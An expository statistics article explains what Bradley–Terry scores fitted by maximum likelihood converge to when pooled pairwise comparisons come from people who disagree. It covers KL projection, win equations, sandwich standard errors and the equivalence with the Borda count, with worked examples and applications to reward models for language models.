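# What a Single-Score Bradley–Terry Fit Converges to When People Disagree

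## What does it mean to fit one score to people who disagree?

The Bradley–Terry model is a statistical model for pairwise comparisons, in which someone picks one of two options. It gives each option a single number, its score, and uses the difference between two scores to calculate the probability that one option beats the other. Statisticians have used it to rate chess players, wines and academic journals, and AI developers now use it to train language models on human judgements. When those judgements come from many people whose tastes or values differ, as they often do, the model still gives each option only one score, and it is unclear whose preferences, if anyone's, the scores describe.

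Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom it is named, rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, says his interest came from taste testing, where no natural measuring scale exists and people judge more easily when given only a few samples at a time.

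### One person, one set of scores

Write s(a) for the score of option a. The model sets the probability of choosing a over b to

P(a over b) = σ(s(a) − s(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The formula is simpler in log-odds, which for a probability p are the logarithm of its odds, p/(1−p). Under a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a over b are exactly s(a) − s(b). Only differences between scores matter, so analysts have to fix the zero by convention. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions making the scores sum to zero or setting the score of one chosen option to zero.

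Suppose one person tastes coffees X and Y blind 40 times and picks X 30 times. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit the model, chooses the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. With d for the gap s(X) − s(Y), the quantity to maximise is

30 log σ(d) + 10 log(1 − σ(d)).

The likelihood peaks where σ(d) = 30/40, so the fitted gap is log 3, or about 1.10. Suppose the same person also compares Y with a third coffee, Z, and picks Y two times in three, which gives a gap of log 2, or about 0.69. Log-odds add, so the odds multiply to 3 × 2 = 6, and the model predicts that X will beat Z six times in seven, even though the taster has never compared them.

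This is a real restriction, and a taster can violate it. Hamilton and colleagues give an equivalent form, the product rule, which is handy for checking data. For any three options,

P(a over b) × P(b over c) × P(c over a) = P(a over c) × P(c over b) × P(b over a).

For any three options, the Bradley–Terry model requires the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A to be exactly as probable as the reverse cycle. The model becomes more restrictive as options are added. Ten options make 45 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, but the model has only nine free parameters. Bradley reports that the model usually fitted well in his food and consumer tests. Where it failed, one or more of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

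### A population of types

The usual justification for the Bradley–Terry formula assumes one decision maker who has a definite utility for each option but perceives it with slight random error. Pooling many people's answers into one fit applies the formula to a group instead. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia call this step a "leap of faith" in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*. Their example is a kidney exchange study in which researchers asked online workers which of two patients should receive a kidney, fitted a single Bradley–Terry model to the pooled answers, and used the resulting ranking to help an algorithm set priorities. People pool answers because it usually improves statistical accuracy. A study of food donations instead fitted a separate model to each stakeholder and combined the models' predictions by voting.

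To see what pooling does, divide the population into types. A type is a group of people who share one utility function, meaning one set of numbers for how much they value each option. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, work with types because learning a separate function for every individual is impractical with finite data. Let type k make up a share wₖ of the population and have utilities uₖ. Draw a person at random and ask for one comparison. With probability wₖ the person belongs to type k, and then chooses a over b with probability σ(uₖ(a) − uₖ(b)). Adding up over the types gives the pooled choice probability:

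P(a over b) = w₁ σ(u₁(a) − u₁(b)) + w₂ σ(u₂(a) − u₂(b)) + …

If 70% of people have a utility gap of 2 in favour of a, and 30% have a gap of 1 in favour of b, the pooled probability of choosing a is 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.27, or about 0.70. Statisticians call such an average a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, and *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) uses this form for two user types. In real data, the weights are shares of comparisons, which match shares of people only if everyone answers equally often. These weights can also vary between pairs if different people see different pairs.

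Bradley and Terry's 1952 article contained a small example of this. Two judges compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets, five times for each pair. Bradley reprints the results. The strengths below are the exponentials of the fitted scores, scaled to sum to one.

| Diet | Judge 1: wins | Judge 1: strength | Judge 2: wins | Judge 2: strength | Pooled: wins | Pooled: strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
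| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 7 | 0.53 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.47 | 5 | 0.30 | 12 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.17 | 10 | 0.33 |

Judge 1 strongly disliked diet 1, while judge 2 liked it best. The pooled fit ranks the diets 2, 3, 1, which matches neither judge's order, and places diet 1 last by a modest margin. A test for any difference between the diets in the pooled data gives a chi-square statistic of 1.07 on 2 degrees of freedom, about what we would expect if the judges had no preferences. An analyst with only the pooled data would therefore see no sign that either judge preferred one diet to another. But the statistic for disagreement between the judges is about 8.5, also on 2 degrees of freedom, and chance alone would produce a value that large less than 2% of the time. These figures are rough because they come from only thirty comparisons.

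### An average of Bradley–Terry models is usually not one

In general, no set of scores reproduces the pooled probabilities, even when every person follows a Bradley–Terry model perfectly, although the pooled scores in the pork example look like ordinary scores. Shirali and colleagues prove this with the product rule, using an example with very little disagreement. In it, half of a population gives coffees Z, Y and X the utilities 1, 2 and 3, and the other half gives them 1, 2 and 4. Everyone ranks the coffees the same way, and the halves differ only in how much they like X.

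| Comparison | First half | Second half | Pooled probability | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y over Z | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 1.000 |
| X over Y | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.806 | 1.424 |
| X over Z | 0.881 | 0.953 | 0.917 | 2.398 |

Under a single Bradley–Terry model, the first two log-odds would add up to the third, but they add up to 2.424 instead. The two products around the triangle should also be equal, but they are 0.0478 and 0.0491. These mismatches arise because the averaging is done on probabilities, while the model adds log-odds, which are a nonlinear function of probability.

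The misfit here is tiny. Scores that match the first two rows exactly would predict 0.919 for X over Z, while the true probability is 0.917, and detecting that difference would take an enormous sample. The proof shows that the single-score model is generally wrong for mixed populations, but it doesn't show how large the error is in a given case. That depends on how sharply the types differ.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the exact condition for a single model to work. Each option must have a positive number h such that, for every pair in the data, the frequency of "a beat b" divided by the frequency of "b beat a" equals h(a)/h(b). An option's score is then the logarithm of its h. They also show that choice probabilities meet this condition exactly when they could have arisen from drawing the winning option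 from one distribution and the losing option, independently, from another. The model is therefore suspect when annotators produce the preferred text by editing the rejected one, because the winner and loser are not independent.

Passing the test does not prove that people agree, however. Suppose two types of equal size have opposite utilities for three items, 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1. Every pooled probability is then 0.5, which a Bradley–Terry model with three equal scores fits perfectly. The same scores would also fit a population in which nobody has any preference.

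With only two options, the fit is exact whatever mixture of people produced the data, because there is one pooled probability to match and the score gap can be set to its log-odds. The gap has to be infinite if everyone picks the same option. Noothigattu and colleagues prove slightly more generally that if the data compare an option with only one other, and each has won at least once, the fitted gap between them matches the observed frequencies exactly. Misfit is possible only when the comparisons form a loop, as they do when people compare all three pairs of three options.

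### Hidden context

Differences between people are only one source of a mixture. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for any information that affects the answers but is not an input to the fitted model. They write utility as u(a, z), where a is the option and z is everything the model does not receive. For a given z, the person picks the option with the higher utility, or tosses a coin if the two are tied. The pooled choice probability is the average of these choices over the distribution of z.

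The formula is the same whatever z stands for, and z can be the annotator's identity. Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college and is trained on feedback from its customers. Most of the customers come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of the customers are well off and income alone determines their choice, the data show a 0.8 probability of preferring the other content. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

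z can also be the instructions. In one part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators compared chatbot responses for helpfulness, and in another they compared them for harmlessness. Merging the two parts without their labels creates a mixture, even if the same annotators worked on both. z can also be a circumstance that nobody recorded, such as the day of the week, or a momentary lapse of judgement, so it includes the ordinary noise in one person's choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that preference learning nearly always involves hidden context, which is hard to dispute when the definition is this broad. They also show that the fitted model then ranks options by their average win rate, or Borda score.

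The equivalence is mathematical, but the remedies differ. If a developer knows which instructions applied to each comparison, they can give the model that information so that it is no longer hidden. This isn't possible for a mood that left no record.

### How a reward model learns from pooled comparisons

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard recipe. Annotators see a prompt with two candidate responses and mark the one they prefer. The developer collects these records across annotators and adjusts the function to minimise the total of

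log(1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. This is maximum likelihood for the Bradley–Terry model again. The main difference from the coffee example is that a neural network computes the scores from the text, so that it can also score responses no annotator has seen. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly.

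The loss does not depend on who gave each answer. If three annotators prefer one response and a fourth prefers the other, and the network is free to fit that pair, the score gap that minimizes the loss is log 3. A single annotator who chose the first response three times out of four would produce the same gap. Halpern and colleagues say this practice assumes that annotators are interchangeable and that their conflicting answers are noisy readings of a shared truth. They note that it has worked well on tasks where people largely agree.

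### A running example

The consequences are easy to calculate in a small example with three options, A, B and C. Sixty per cent of people rank them A, B, C, and forty per cent rank them B, C, A. Everyone chooses by their own ranking without error, which is the extreme case of a Bradley–Terry chooser with very large utility gaps.

| Comparison | 60% type (A, B, C) | 40% type (B, C, A) | Pooled choice probability |
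|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| A over C | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B over C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The product rule fails here. The cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" has probability 0.6 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.24, but the reverse cycle has probability zero because nobody picks C over B. No set of scores can therefore reproduce the table. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that the likelihood remains strictly concave even when the product rule fails, so the estimates still converge to a single fit as the data grow.

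## What does the fit converge to as the data grow?

Maximum likelihood estimation finds the scores with the smallest average loss over the recorded comparisons. By the law of large numbers, the average loss for any fixed set of scores converges to its expected value over the population as the number of comparisons grows. The fit converges to the scores that minimise this expected loss. Statisticians call these scores the pseudo-true parameter, because they take the place of a true value even when, as in the running example, there isn't one.

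To write down the expected loss, suppose each comparison presents a random pair to a new person drawn at random from the population. Let q(a,b) be the share of comparisons between a and b. For each pair, let p be the pooled choice probability P(a over b), and let f = σ(s(a) − s(b)) be the same probability as predicted from the scores.

### From log-loss to KL divergence

A comparison costs −log f if a wins and −log(1 − f) if b wins. Since a wins with probability p, the expected loss is

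L(s) = Σ q(a,b) [ −p log f − (1 − p) log(1 − f) ],

where the sum runs over pairs. Now replace log f with log p − log(p/f), and do the same for log(1 − f). The bracket splits into two parts:

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), and

p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

The first part is the entropy of the answer. It depends only on the population, so no choice of scores can reduce it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the fitted probability from the pooled one, written KL(p‖f). It is zero when f = p and positive otherwise. Therefore

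L(s) = constant + Σ q(a,b) KL(p‖f).

Minimising the loss is the same as minimising the average KL divergence between the pooled probabilities and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. As the data grow, the fit therefore converges to the KL projection of the pooled probabilities onto the Bradley–Terry family.

Pukdee and colleagues prove this decomposition for reward models, where the average runs over prompts as well as pairs. They contrast it with modeling the whole dataset, which would also require predicting which responses appear together. The Bradley–Terry loss involves only which response wins, given the pair. How often each pair is compared still affects the fit because it sets that pair's weight, and a pair that nobody compares has weight zero. If some set of scores reproduces the pooled probability of every compared pair, the divergence falls to zero and the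 limiting fit reproduces those probabilities too.

The general theory is much older and applies to any statistical model. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) credits Berk and Huber with first asking, independently, what maximum likelihood estimates converge to when the model is wrong. Huber gave very general conditions under which the estimates still converge. Berk mentioned the information-theoretic interpretation of the limit in passing, and White made it central. The Stanford lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give a short derivation along the lines above and also use the term "KL-projection".

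"Closest" here means having the smallest KL divergence, which can differ between errors of the same size. Suppose 10% of people choose a. A fitted probability of 19% gives a KL divergence of 0.031 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A fitted probability of 1% is also off by nine points, but it gives 0.144 nats, nearly five times as much. The divergence is largest for scores that make a common answer look almost impossible.

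### Fitted wins equal actual wins

Calculus turns the minimisation into a set of equations with a simple meaning. The derivative of a pair's expected loss with respect to the gap s(a) − s(b) is f − p. Raising s(a) widens a's gap over every opponent at once, so at the minimum the weighted errors for each option must cancel:

Σ q(a,b) f(a,b) = Σ q(a,b) P(a over b), summing over a's opponents b.

The left-hand side is the share of all comparisons that the fit predicts *a* will win, and the right-hand side is the share that *a* actually wins. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, credit Fienberg with the version for finite data. In a sports league, this means that each team's predicted wins over the season add up to its actual wins. The predictions for individual matches can be badly wrong as long as the errors cancel out for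 each team.

In the running example, suppose the design samples the three pairs equally often. If each pair is compared once, A wins 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 comparisons on average, B wins 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 and C wins 0.4 + 0 = 0.4. The fitted probabilities must give the same totals.

Butler and Whelan describe a procedure by Ford (1957) that finds the solution. It works with strengths, π = e^s. Each pass divides an option's wins by the sum of 1/(π(a) + π(b)) over its comparisons, using the strengths from the previous pass. If all three strengths start at 1, the first pass gives 1.2, 1.4 and 0.4, which means gaps of a − b = −0.154 and b − c = 1.253. The second pass gives −0.225 and 1.480. The procedure settles at

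a − b ≈ −0.305 and b − c ≈ 1.546.

| Comparison | Pooled probability | Fitted probability | Pooled minus fitted | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.600 | 0.424 | +0.176 | 0.062 |
| A over C | 0.600 | 0.776 | −0.176 | 0.077 |
| B over C | 1.000 | 0.824 | +0.176 | 0.193 |

The average loss from misfit is about 0.11 nats per comparison. Predicting 0.5 for every pair would raise this to 0.24 nats, so the best single set of scores removes slightly more than half of the avoidable loss. The errors are all the same size because A's error against B has to offset its error against C, and the same holds for B and C.

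The fit puts B first, although 60% of people prefer A to B. Scoring B above A lowers the loss only slightly, from 0.116 nats for the best fit with A and B tied to 0.111 nats.

For a given design, the win totals determine the limiting fit, so different populations can have the same one. For example, a population with pooled probabilities of 0.5 for A over B, 0.7 for A over C and 0.9 for B over C has the same totals as the previous example (1.2, 1.4 and 0.4), and therefore the same fitted scores. But its misfit is only 0.017 nats, less than a sixth of the earlier population's. An analyst who has the scores but not the results for each pair cannot tell the two populations apart.

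### When is the limit finite and unique?

The loss is a convex function of the scores, which rules out false minima. To see when the minimum is unique, move the scores in some direction v. Each pair contributes

q f (1 − f) (v(a) − v(b))²

to the curvature of the loss. The total is zero only if v takes the same value at both ends of every compared pair. If the compared pairs link all the options together, v must then be the same for every option. Moving in that direction adds a constant to all the scores, which changes no prediction. So once we fix the zero, there is at most one minimum. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this linking, called connectedness, is necessary as well as sufficient.

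Suppose people compare coffees with coffees and teas with teas, but never a coffee with a tea. The fit then determines the score gaps within each group, but any gap between the groups gives the same loss. Reward data usually have this structure, since annotators compare responses to the same prompt. In an unrestricted fit, the data therefore don't determine the difference between the scores of responses to two different prompts.

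A connected design does not guarantee a finite minimum. If everyone prefers X to Y, the gap between their scores can grow without limit. Ford's condition for finite estimates, as Butler and Whelan state it, is that the options cannot be split into two groups with one group winning every comparison between them. Equivalently, suppose we draw an arrow from a to b whenever a beats b with positive probability. The limiting fit is finite and unique if we can get from every option to every other by following arrows. This property is called strong connectedness.

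The running example meets the condition, even though everyone prefers B to C. A sometimes beats B, B always beats C and C sometimes beats A, so the arrows form a cycle through all three options. If every person chooses with some logistic noise, every option has a chance of winning each comparison, so connectedness alone is enough. A finite sample can still fail the condition by chance, for example if a rarely chosen option has no wins yet.

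When the condition fails, some of the score gaps are usually still finite. Butler and Whelan show that the fitted probability of a over b is strictly between 0 and 1 if arrows lead both ways between them, possibly through other options. It is 1 if they lead only from a to b, and arbitrary if they lead neither way. Suppose everyone prefers A and B to C and D, while 60% prefer A to B and 70% prefer C to D. The gap between the two groups is infinite, but the gaps within them are finite, at log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 between A and B and log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 between C and D. Software that does not check for this will keep increasing the gap between the groups until it reaches its iteration limit.

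### What a ridge penalty does

A common remedy is a ridge penalty, which adds (λ/2) Σ s(a)² to the loss for some positive λ. The penalised loss curves upwards in every direction, so it always has exactly one minimum, at finite scores. The win equations change to

actual win share = fitted win share + λ s(a).

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove this relation in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* for mixed annotators and equal sampling, up to the scaling of λ. The fit underestimates how often options with positive scores win and overestimates how often options with negative scores win. The penalty also makes the scores sum to zero.

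The penalty produces numbers that the data don't determine. If everyone prefers X to Y and there are no other options, the penalised gap is 2.13 with λ = 0.1, 3.91 with λ = 0.01 and 5.83 with λ = 0.001. The size of the gap depends on the analyst's choice of λ, so it doesn't measure strength of preference. With the unconnected coffees and teas, adding the win equations within each group shows that each group's scores must average zero. The penalty therefore has the same effect as assuming that the average coffee is as good as the average tea.

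These results hold when the penalty's weight relative to the average loss stays constant as the data grow. If its total weight stays fixed instead, its influence shrinks and the fit approaches the unpenalised limit, if a finite one exists.

### When the projection is exact

The product rule for three options is a special case of a test that works for any comparison design. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* states it in log-odds. Suppose that the compared pairs connect all the options and that no pooled probability is 0 or 1. Then a set of scores can reproduce the pooled probabilities exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of compared pairs. For a loop from a to b to c and back,

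log-odds(a over b) + log-odds(b over c) + log-odds(c over a) = 0.

The condition is necessary because score differences around a loop always cancel. To show that it is sufficient, we set one option's score to zero and score each of the others by adding up the log-odds along a chain of compared pairs that leads to it. When all the loop sums are zero, every chain to an option gives it the same score.

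With m options and k compared pairs, there are k − m + 1 independent loops to check. If people compare every pair of ten options, there are 36 loops. If people compare each new option with only one earlier option, there are no loops, so a perfect fit is no evidence for the model.

The size of a loop sum also indicates how much the projection loses. For the two groups of coffee drinkers who differed only in how much they liked X, the sum is 1.000 + 1.424 − 2.398 = 0.026. With equal sampling, the limiting fit loses about four millionths of a nat per comparison, so a standard test at the 5% level would need nearly 900,000 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the misfit. In the running example, the loop sum is infinite because the log-odds of B over C are infinite.

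### A least-squares approximation

When all the pooled probabilities are fairly close to 0.5, the limiting fit has a simple approximate formula. Write ℓ for the pooled log-odds of a pair and d for its fitted gap. Near 0.5, a change of 1 in log-odds moves the probability by about a quarter, and KL(p‖f) is approximately (ℓ − d)²/8. The limiting fit therefore comes close to minimising

Σ q(a,b) [ ℓ(a,b) − (s(a) − s(b)) ]².

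When the log-odds are small, the fitted scores are approximately a weighted least-squares projection of the log-odds. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* proves that if all the log-odds are at most ε in size, the error in the scores shrinks like ε³. Under this approximation, the log-odds split into a part that scores can represent and a part that circulates around loops, and the fit discards the second part. Discarding it adds roughly one-eighth of its weighted sum of squares to the loss. The paper uses the approximation to construct a case in which the fitted ranking reverses a majority preference.

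If people compare all m options equally often, an option's approximate score is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by m. Suppose 55% prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C and 65% prefer B to C. The approximation gives a − b = −0.006 and b − c = 0.413. In the exact fit, A and B tie because each wins 1.1 comparisons per round on average, and both score 0.405 above C. The approximation can also be accurate when the log-odds are larger. In votes on chatbots where the largest log-odds was close to 1.8, the paper's rule predicted a loss of 0.0038 bits per comparison, and the actual loss was 0.0034.

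### A different target: squared error in log-odds

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, use the least-squares formula itself as the target when ranking language models. They estimate the choice probabilities for each prompt with any machine-learning method, convert them to log-odds, and find the scores whose differences are closest to those log-odds in squared error, weighting all pairs equally. They then average the scores over prompts, correcting for errors in the estimated probabilities. This recovers the Bradley–Terry scores if that model is right. Even when it is wrong, the target for a given prompt has the advantage of not depending on how often each pair was compared.

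Squared error in log-odds and KL divergence weight errors on near-unanimous pairs very differently. Predicting 0.99 when the true probability is 0.999 gives a log-odds error of 2.31, almost the same as predicting 0.5 when the true probability is 0.91, so the squared errors are nearly equal. The KL divergence is 0.007 nats in the first case and 0.39 nats in the second.

The choice between maximum likelihood and the squared-error projection can change who comes first. Suppose 60% prefer A to B, 80% prefer A to C and 99% prefer B to C, with equal sampling. Maximum likelihood puts A ahead of B by 0.017. The squared-error projection puts B ahead of A by 0.80, because B's 99% win over C has log-odds of 4.6 and dominates the sum. In the running example, the squared-error target does not exist until someone truncates the probability of 1, whereas maximum likelihood needs no truncation. Truncating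 at 0.99 puts B ahead of A by 1.13, and truncating at 0.999 raises the lead to 1.90. Neither target is more correct in general, but a report of "Bradley–Terry scores" from mixed data needs to specify which one it used.

### What a standard error measures

With finite data, the estimates scatter around the limiting fit. The usual standard errors assume that the model is correct, and White showed that the standard tests built on maximum likelihood are invalid when it isn't. The replacement is the sandwich variance. For n independent comparisons it is

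H⁻¹ J H⁻¹ / n,

where H is the average curvature of the loss at the limiting fit and J is the variance of the slope of the loss for one comparison. The name comes from J's position between two copies of H⁻¹. A pair's contribution to H is proportional to f(1 − f), and its contribution to J is proportional to p(1 − p) + (p − f)². If the model is right then p = f, so J equals H and the formula reduces to the usual one, H⁻¹/n.

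The table applies this to the running example with 3,000 comparisons. The last two rows change how the comparisons are collected and adjust J to match.

| Standard error | a − b | b − c |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0.056 | 0.064 |
| Sandwich, pairs drawn at random, a new person each time | 0.057 | 0.053 |
| Sandwich, exactly 1,000 of each pair, a new person each time | 0.053 | 0.045 |
| Sandwich, 1,000 people who each judge all three pairs | 0.070 | 0.011 |

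For b − c, the usual formula overstates the uncertainty by about a fifth compared with the second row. The error can go in either direction. *Models as Approximations* (Buja et al.) makes this point about regression and also shows that randomness in the inputs adds sampling error when the model is wrong, which explains the difference between the second and third rows. If the model were correct, these large-sample standard errors would be the same whether the number of comparisons per pair was random or fixed.

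The last row matters most for data from people who disagree. One person's answers all reflect the same preferences, so they are not independent draws from the population. Here the only uncertainty is how many of the 1,000 people belong to each type, and that affects a − b much more than b − c. Treating the 3,000 answers as independent would make the interval for a − b too narrow. Calculating J from each person's total contribution, instead of from single comparisons, corrects this.

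The sandwich is a large-sample formula, and *A Pivot-Based Improvement to Sandwich-Based Confidence Intervals* (2015) warns that in small samples its intervals can cover the limiting value much less often than their stated confidence level. Standard errors for single scores also depend on how the analyst fixed the zero, though standard errors for gaps between scores do not. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that, when the model is correct, making the scores sum to zero minimises their total variance, while fixing a poorly chosen reference option at zero adds that option's uncertainty to every other score.

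David Freedman raised a more basic objection in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2012). He argued that the usual standard errors are nearly right when the model is nearly right, and that when the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich gives a better variance for parameters that are probably meaningless, except perhaps as descriptive statistics. The limiting Bradley–Terry scores at least have a precise descriptive meaning, since they are the ones that reproduce every option's share of wins under the given design. With 3,000 independent comparisons in the running example, the estimated a − b would typically lie more than five standard errors below zero. That is strong evidence that the limiting fit ranks B above A, even though 60% of people prefer A.

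## Why does the fitted ranking match a Borda count?

In the running example, the limiting fit ranks the options B, A, C. The Borda count, a voting rule, gives the same order. The two rankings agree for any population if every pair of options is equally likely to be compared and each option has its own free score.

### Points on a ballot

Jean-Charles de Borda, a member of the French Academy of Sciences, criticised the Academy for electing members by plurality, which counts only first choices (*Globally Homogenous Mixture Components and Local Heterogeneity of Rank Data*, 2016). In 1781 he proposed that each voter rank all the candidates instead. A candidate gets one point from a voter for every candidate the voter ranks lower, so with m candidates, a voter's first choice gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2 and the last gets none.

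Suppose 100 people from the running example fill in ballots.

| Option | Points from 60 people (A, B, C) | Points from 40 people (B, C, A) | Total | Points per person | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Counting first choices would elect A by 60 votes to 40. B wins the Borda count because nobody ranks it last, while 40 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. Critics object that the Borda count can favour bland options over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

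### From points to win probabilities

Each point on a ballot stands for a win in a pairwise comparison, since a voter who ranks a above b would choose a over b. Averaged over voters, the points that a earns against b equal P(a over b). Therefore

points per person for a = Σ P(a over b), summing over the m − 1 other options b.

Dividing by m − 1 gives the Borda score in the last column of the table. This score is the probability that a random person prefers a to another option picked at random.

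Some authors scale the score differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues include the option itself among its possible opponents and count that case as a tie, which turns the points per person into (points + ½)/m. The scores for A, B and C become 0.567, 0.633 and 0.3. *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* subtracts an option's losses from its wins. Each version multiplies every option's points by the same positive constant and then adds the same constant, so the ranking doesn't change. This relies on every opponent being equally likely. If some opponents come up more often, the Borda score gives them more weight and can rank the options differently from a Borda count of the ballots.

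The pairwise definition doesn't require ranked ballots. It works even when each person answers only one question, or when people choose with some noise and so have no fixed ranking. Most other rules that award points by position need the ballots. Suppose one voter ranks three options B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B. Every pair is split one to one, as it would be if the rankings were A, B, C and C, B, A. Plurality gives A no votes in the first case and one in the second, so it can't be calculated from the pairwise results. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count is the only rule of this kind, up to rescaling, that pairwise proportions determine.

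### The theorem and its proof

The general version allows some options to appear more often than others. Let D be a probability distribution over the options, and suppose the comparison design draws both options in each comparison independently from D. The Borda score is then

Borda(a) = Σ D(b) P(a over b),

where the sum includes a itself, with P(a over a) = ½. Suppose also that the fit is unrestricted, the data are unlimited and the limiting fit is finite. Then, for any two options that D can produce,

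s(a) > s(b) exactly when Borda(a) > Borda(b).

The proof starts from the win equations, which make each option's fitted wins equal its actual wins:

Σ q(a,b) σ(s(a) − s(b)) = Σ q(a,b) P(a over b).

Because the draws are independent, q(a,b) is proportional to D(a)D(b). The factor D(a) appears in every term on both sides, so it cancels. Adding the tie of a with itself contributes the same amount to each side, because σ(0) = ½. The right-hand side is now the Borda score, and the equation becomes

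Borda(a) = Σ D(b) σ(s(a) − s(b)).

Now define a function of a single number t:

F(t) = Σ D(b) σ(t − s(b)).

F(t) is the probability, according to the fitted model, that an option with score t would beat a random opponent. It strictly increases with t because σ is strictly increasing. Since Borda(a) = F(s(a)) by the equation above, and F is the same function for every option, the fitted scores and the Borda scores rank the options identically, including ties.

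The independence assumption gives every option the same distribution of opponents. If a were compared mostly with weak opponents and b mostly with strong ones, F would differ between them, and the last step would fail.

In the running example, the fitted gaps of 0.305 between B and A and 1.546 between B and C give B a probability of 0.576 of beating A and 0.824 of beating C. These average 0.7, B's Borda score. The same calculation gives (0.424 + 0.776)/2 = 0.6 for A and (0.176 + 0.224)/2 = 0.2 for C.

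Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the result for equal sampling with a ridge penalty, which guarantees a finite fit. The penalty adds a positive multiple of s(a) to F(s(a)), and the sum rises with the score, so the order stays the same however strong the penalty is. But if D is uneven, the multiple differs between options, and the proof works only if the penalty also weights each option by D.

The theorem needs unlimited data only to turn observed frequencies into pooled probabilities. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), which studies websites where users vote between chatbots, proves it for a finite set of votes. If every pair of chatbots has the same number of votes, the fitted ranking is the ranking by total wins. The paper notes that the two rankings may differ when some pairs have more votes than others.

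Because the fitted ranking matches the Borda count, an unrestricted fit never reverses a unanimous preference. If everyone ranks a above b, then anyone who ranks b above some third option also ranks a above that option. So a wins at least as often as b against every other opponent and always beats b, which gives a the higher Borda score.

The theorem applies to the labels that go into the fit, which are not always the raw answers. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers first replace the answers for each pair with the majority's choice. The fit then ranks options by how many majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the running example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so this preprocessing moves A to the top. Because A now wins every comparison, the fit needs a ridge penalty to keep A's score finite.

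### Only the order carries over

The fitted scores differ from Borda scores. A Borda score is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1, while fitted scores have no upper or lower limit. With two options, if 90% of people choose the first, the Borda scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and the difference between the fitted scores is log 9, or about 2.20. If 99% choose it, the difference between the Borda scores rises from 0.80 to 0.98, but the difference between the fitted scores more than doubles, to about 4.60.

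The function F that connects Borda scores to fitted scores also depends on the scores of all the other options. Two options from different sets can therefore have the same Borda score, say 0.7, but different fitted leads over the average option in their set. This doesn't affect which option comes first, but it matters to a developer who trains a language model on the scores, because the size of the gaps affects how strongly the training favours one response over another.

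### From chess tournaments to reward models

The result is as old as the Bradley–Terry model. In a round-robin chess tournament, every player meets every other player the same number of times, and organisers rank the players by games won. Zermelo's 1928 paper, translated as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001), starts from this practice. He wanted a method that would also work when some players had met more often than others. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo proved that in a balanced tournament his fitted strengths put the players in the same order as their total scores, provided the estimates are finite.

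Ford proved the same thing in 1957, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's paper. Glickman reports that Bühlmann and Huber showed in 1963 that, among models that turn score differences into probabilities, only the logistic model always ranks players by total score in a balanced tournament. If we replace the logistic function with the normal curve, for example, the derivative of the loss multiplies each pair's error by a weight that depends on the fitted probability, so the resulting equations no longer depend only on win totals.

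Halpern and colleagues trace the proof's central equation from Zermelo through Bradley and Terry, and then Ford, to restatements by Daniels in 1969 and Jech in 1983. They note that all these authors assumed a Bradley–Terry model had generated the results. The algebra doesn't need that assumption, because the scores that maximise the likelihood satisfy the win equations whether or not the model is true. Halpern and colleagues credit *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) with the version closest to the modern theorem.

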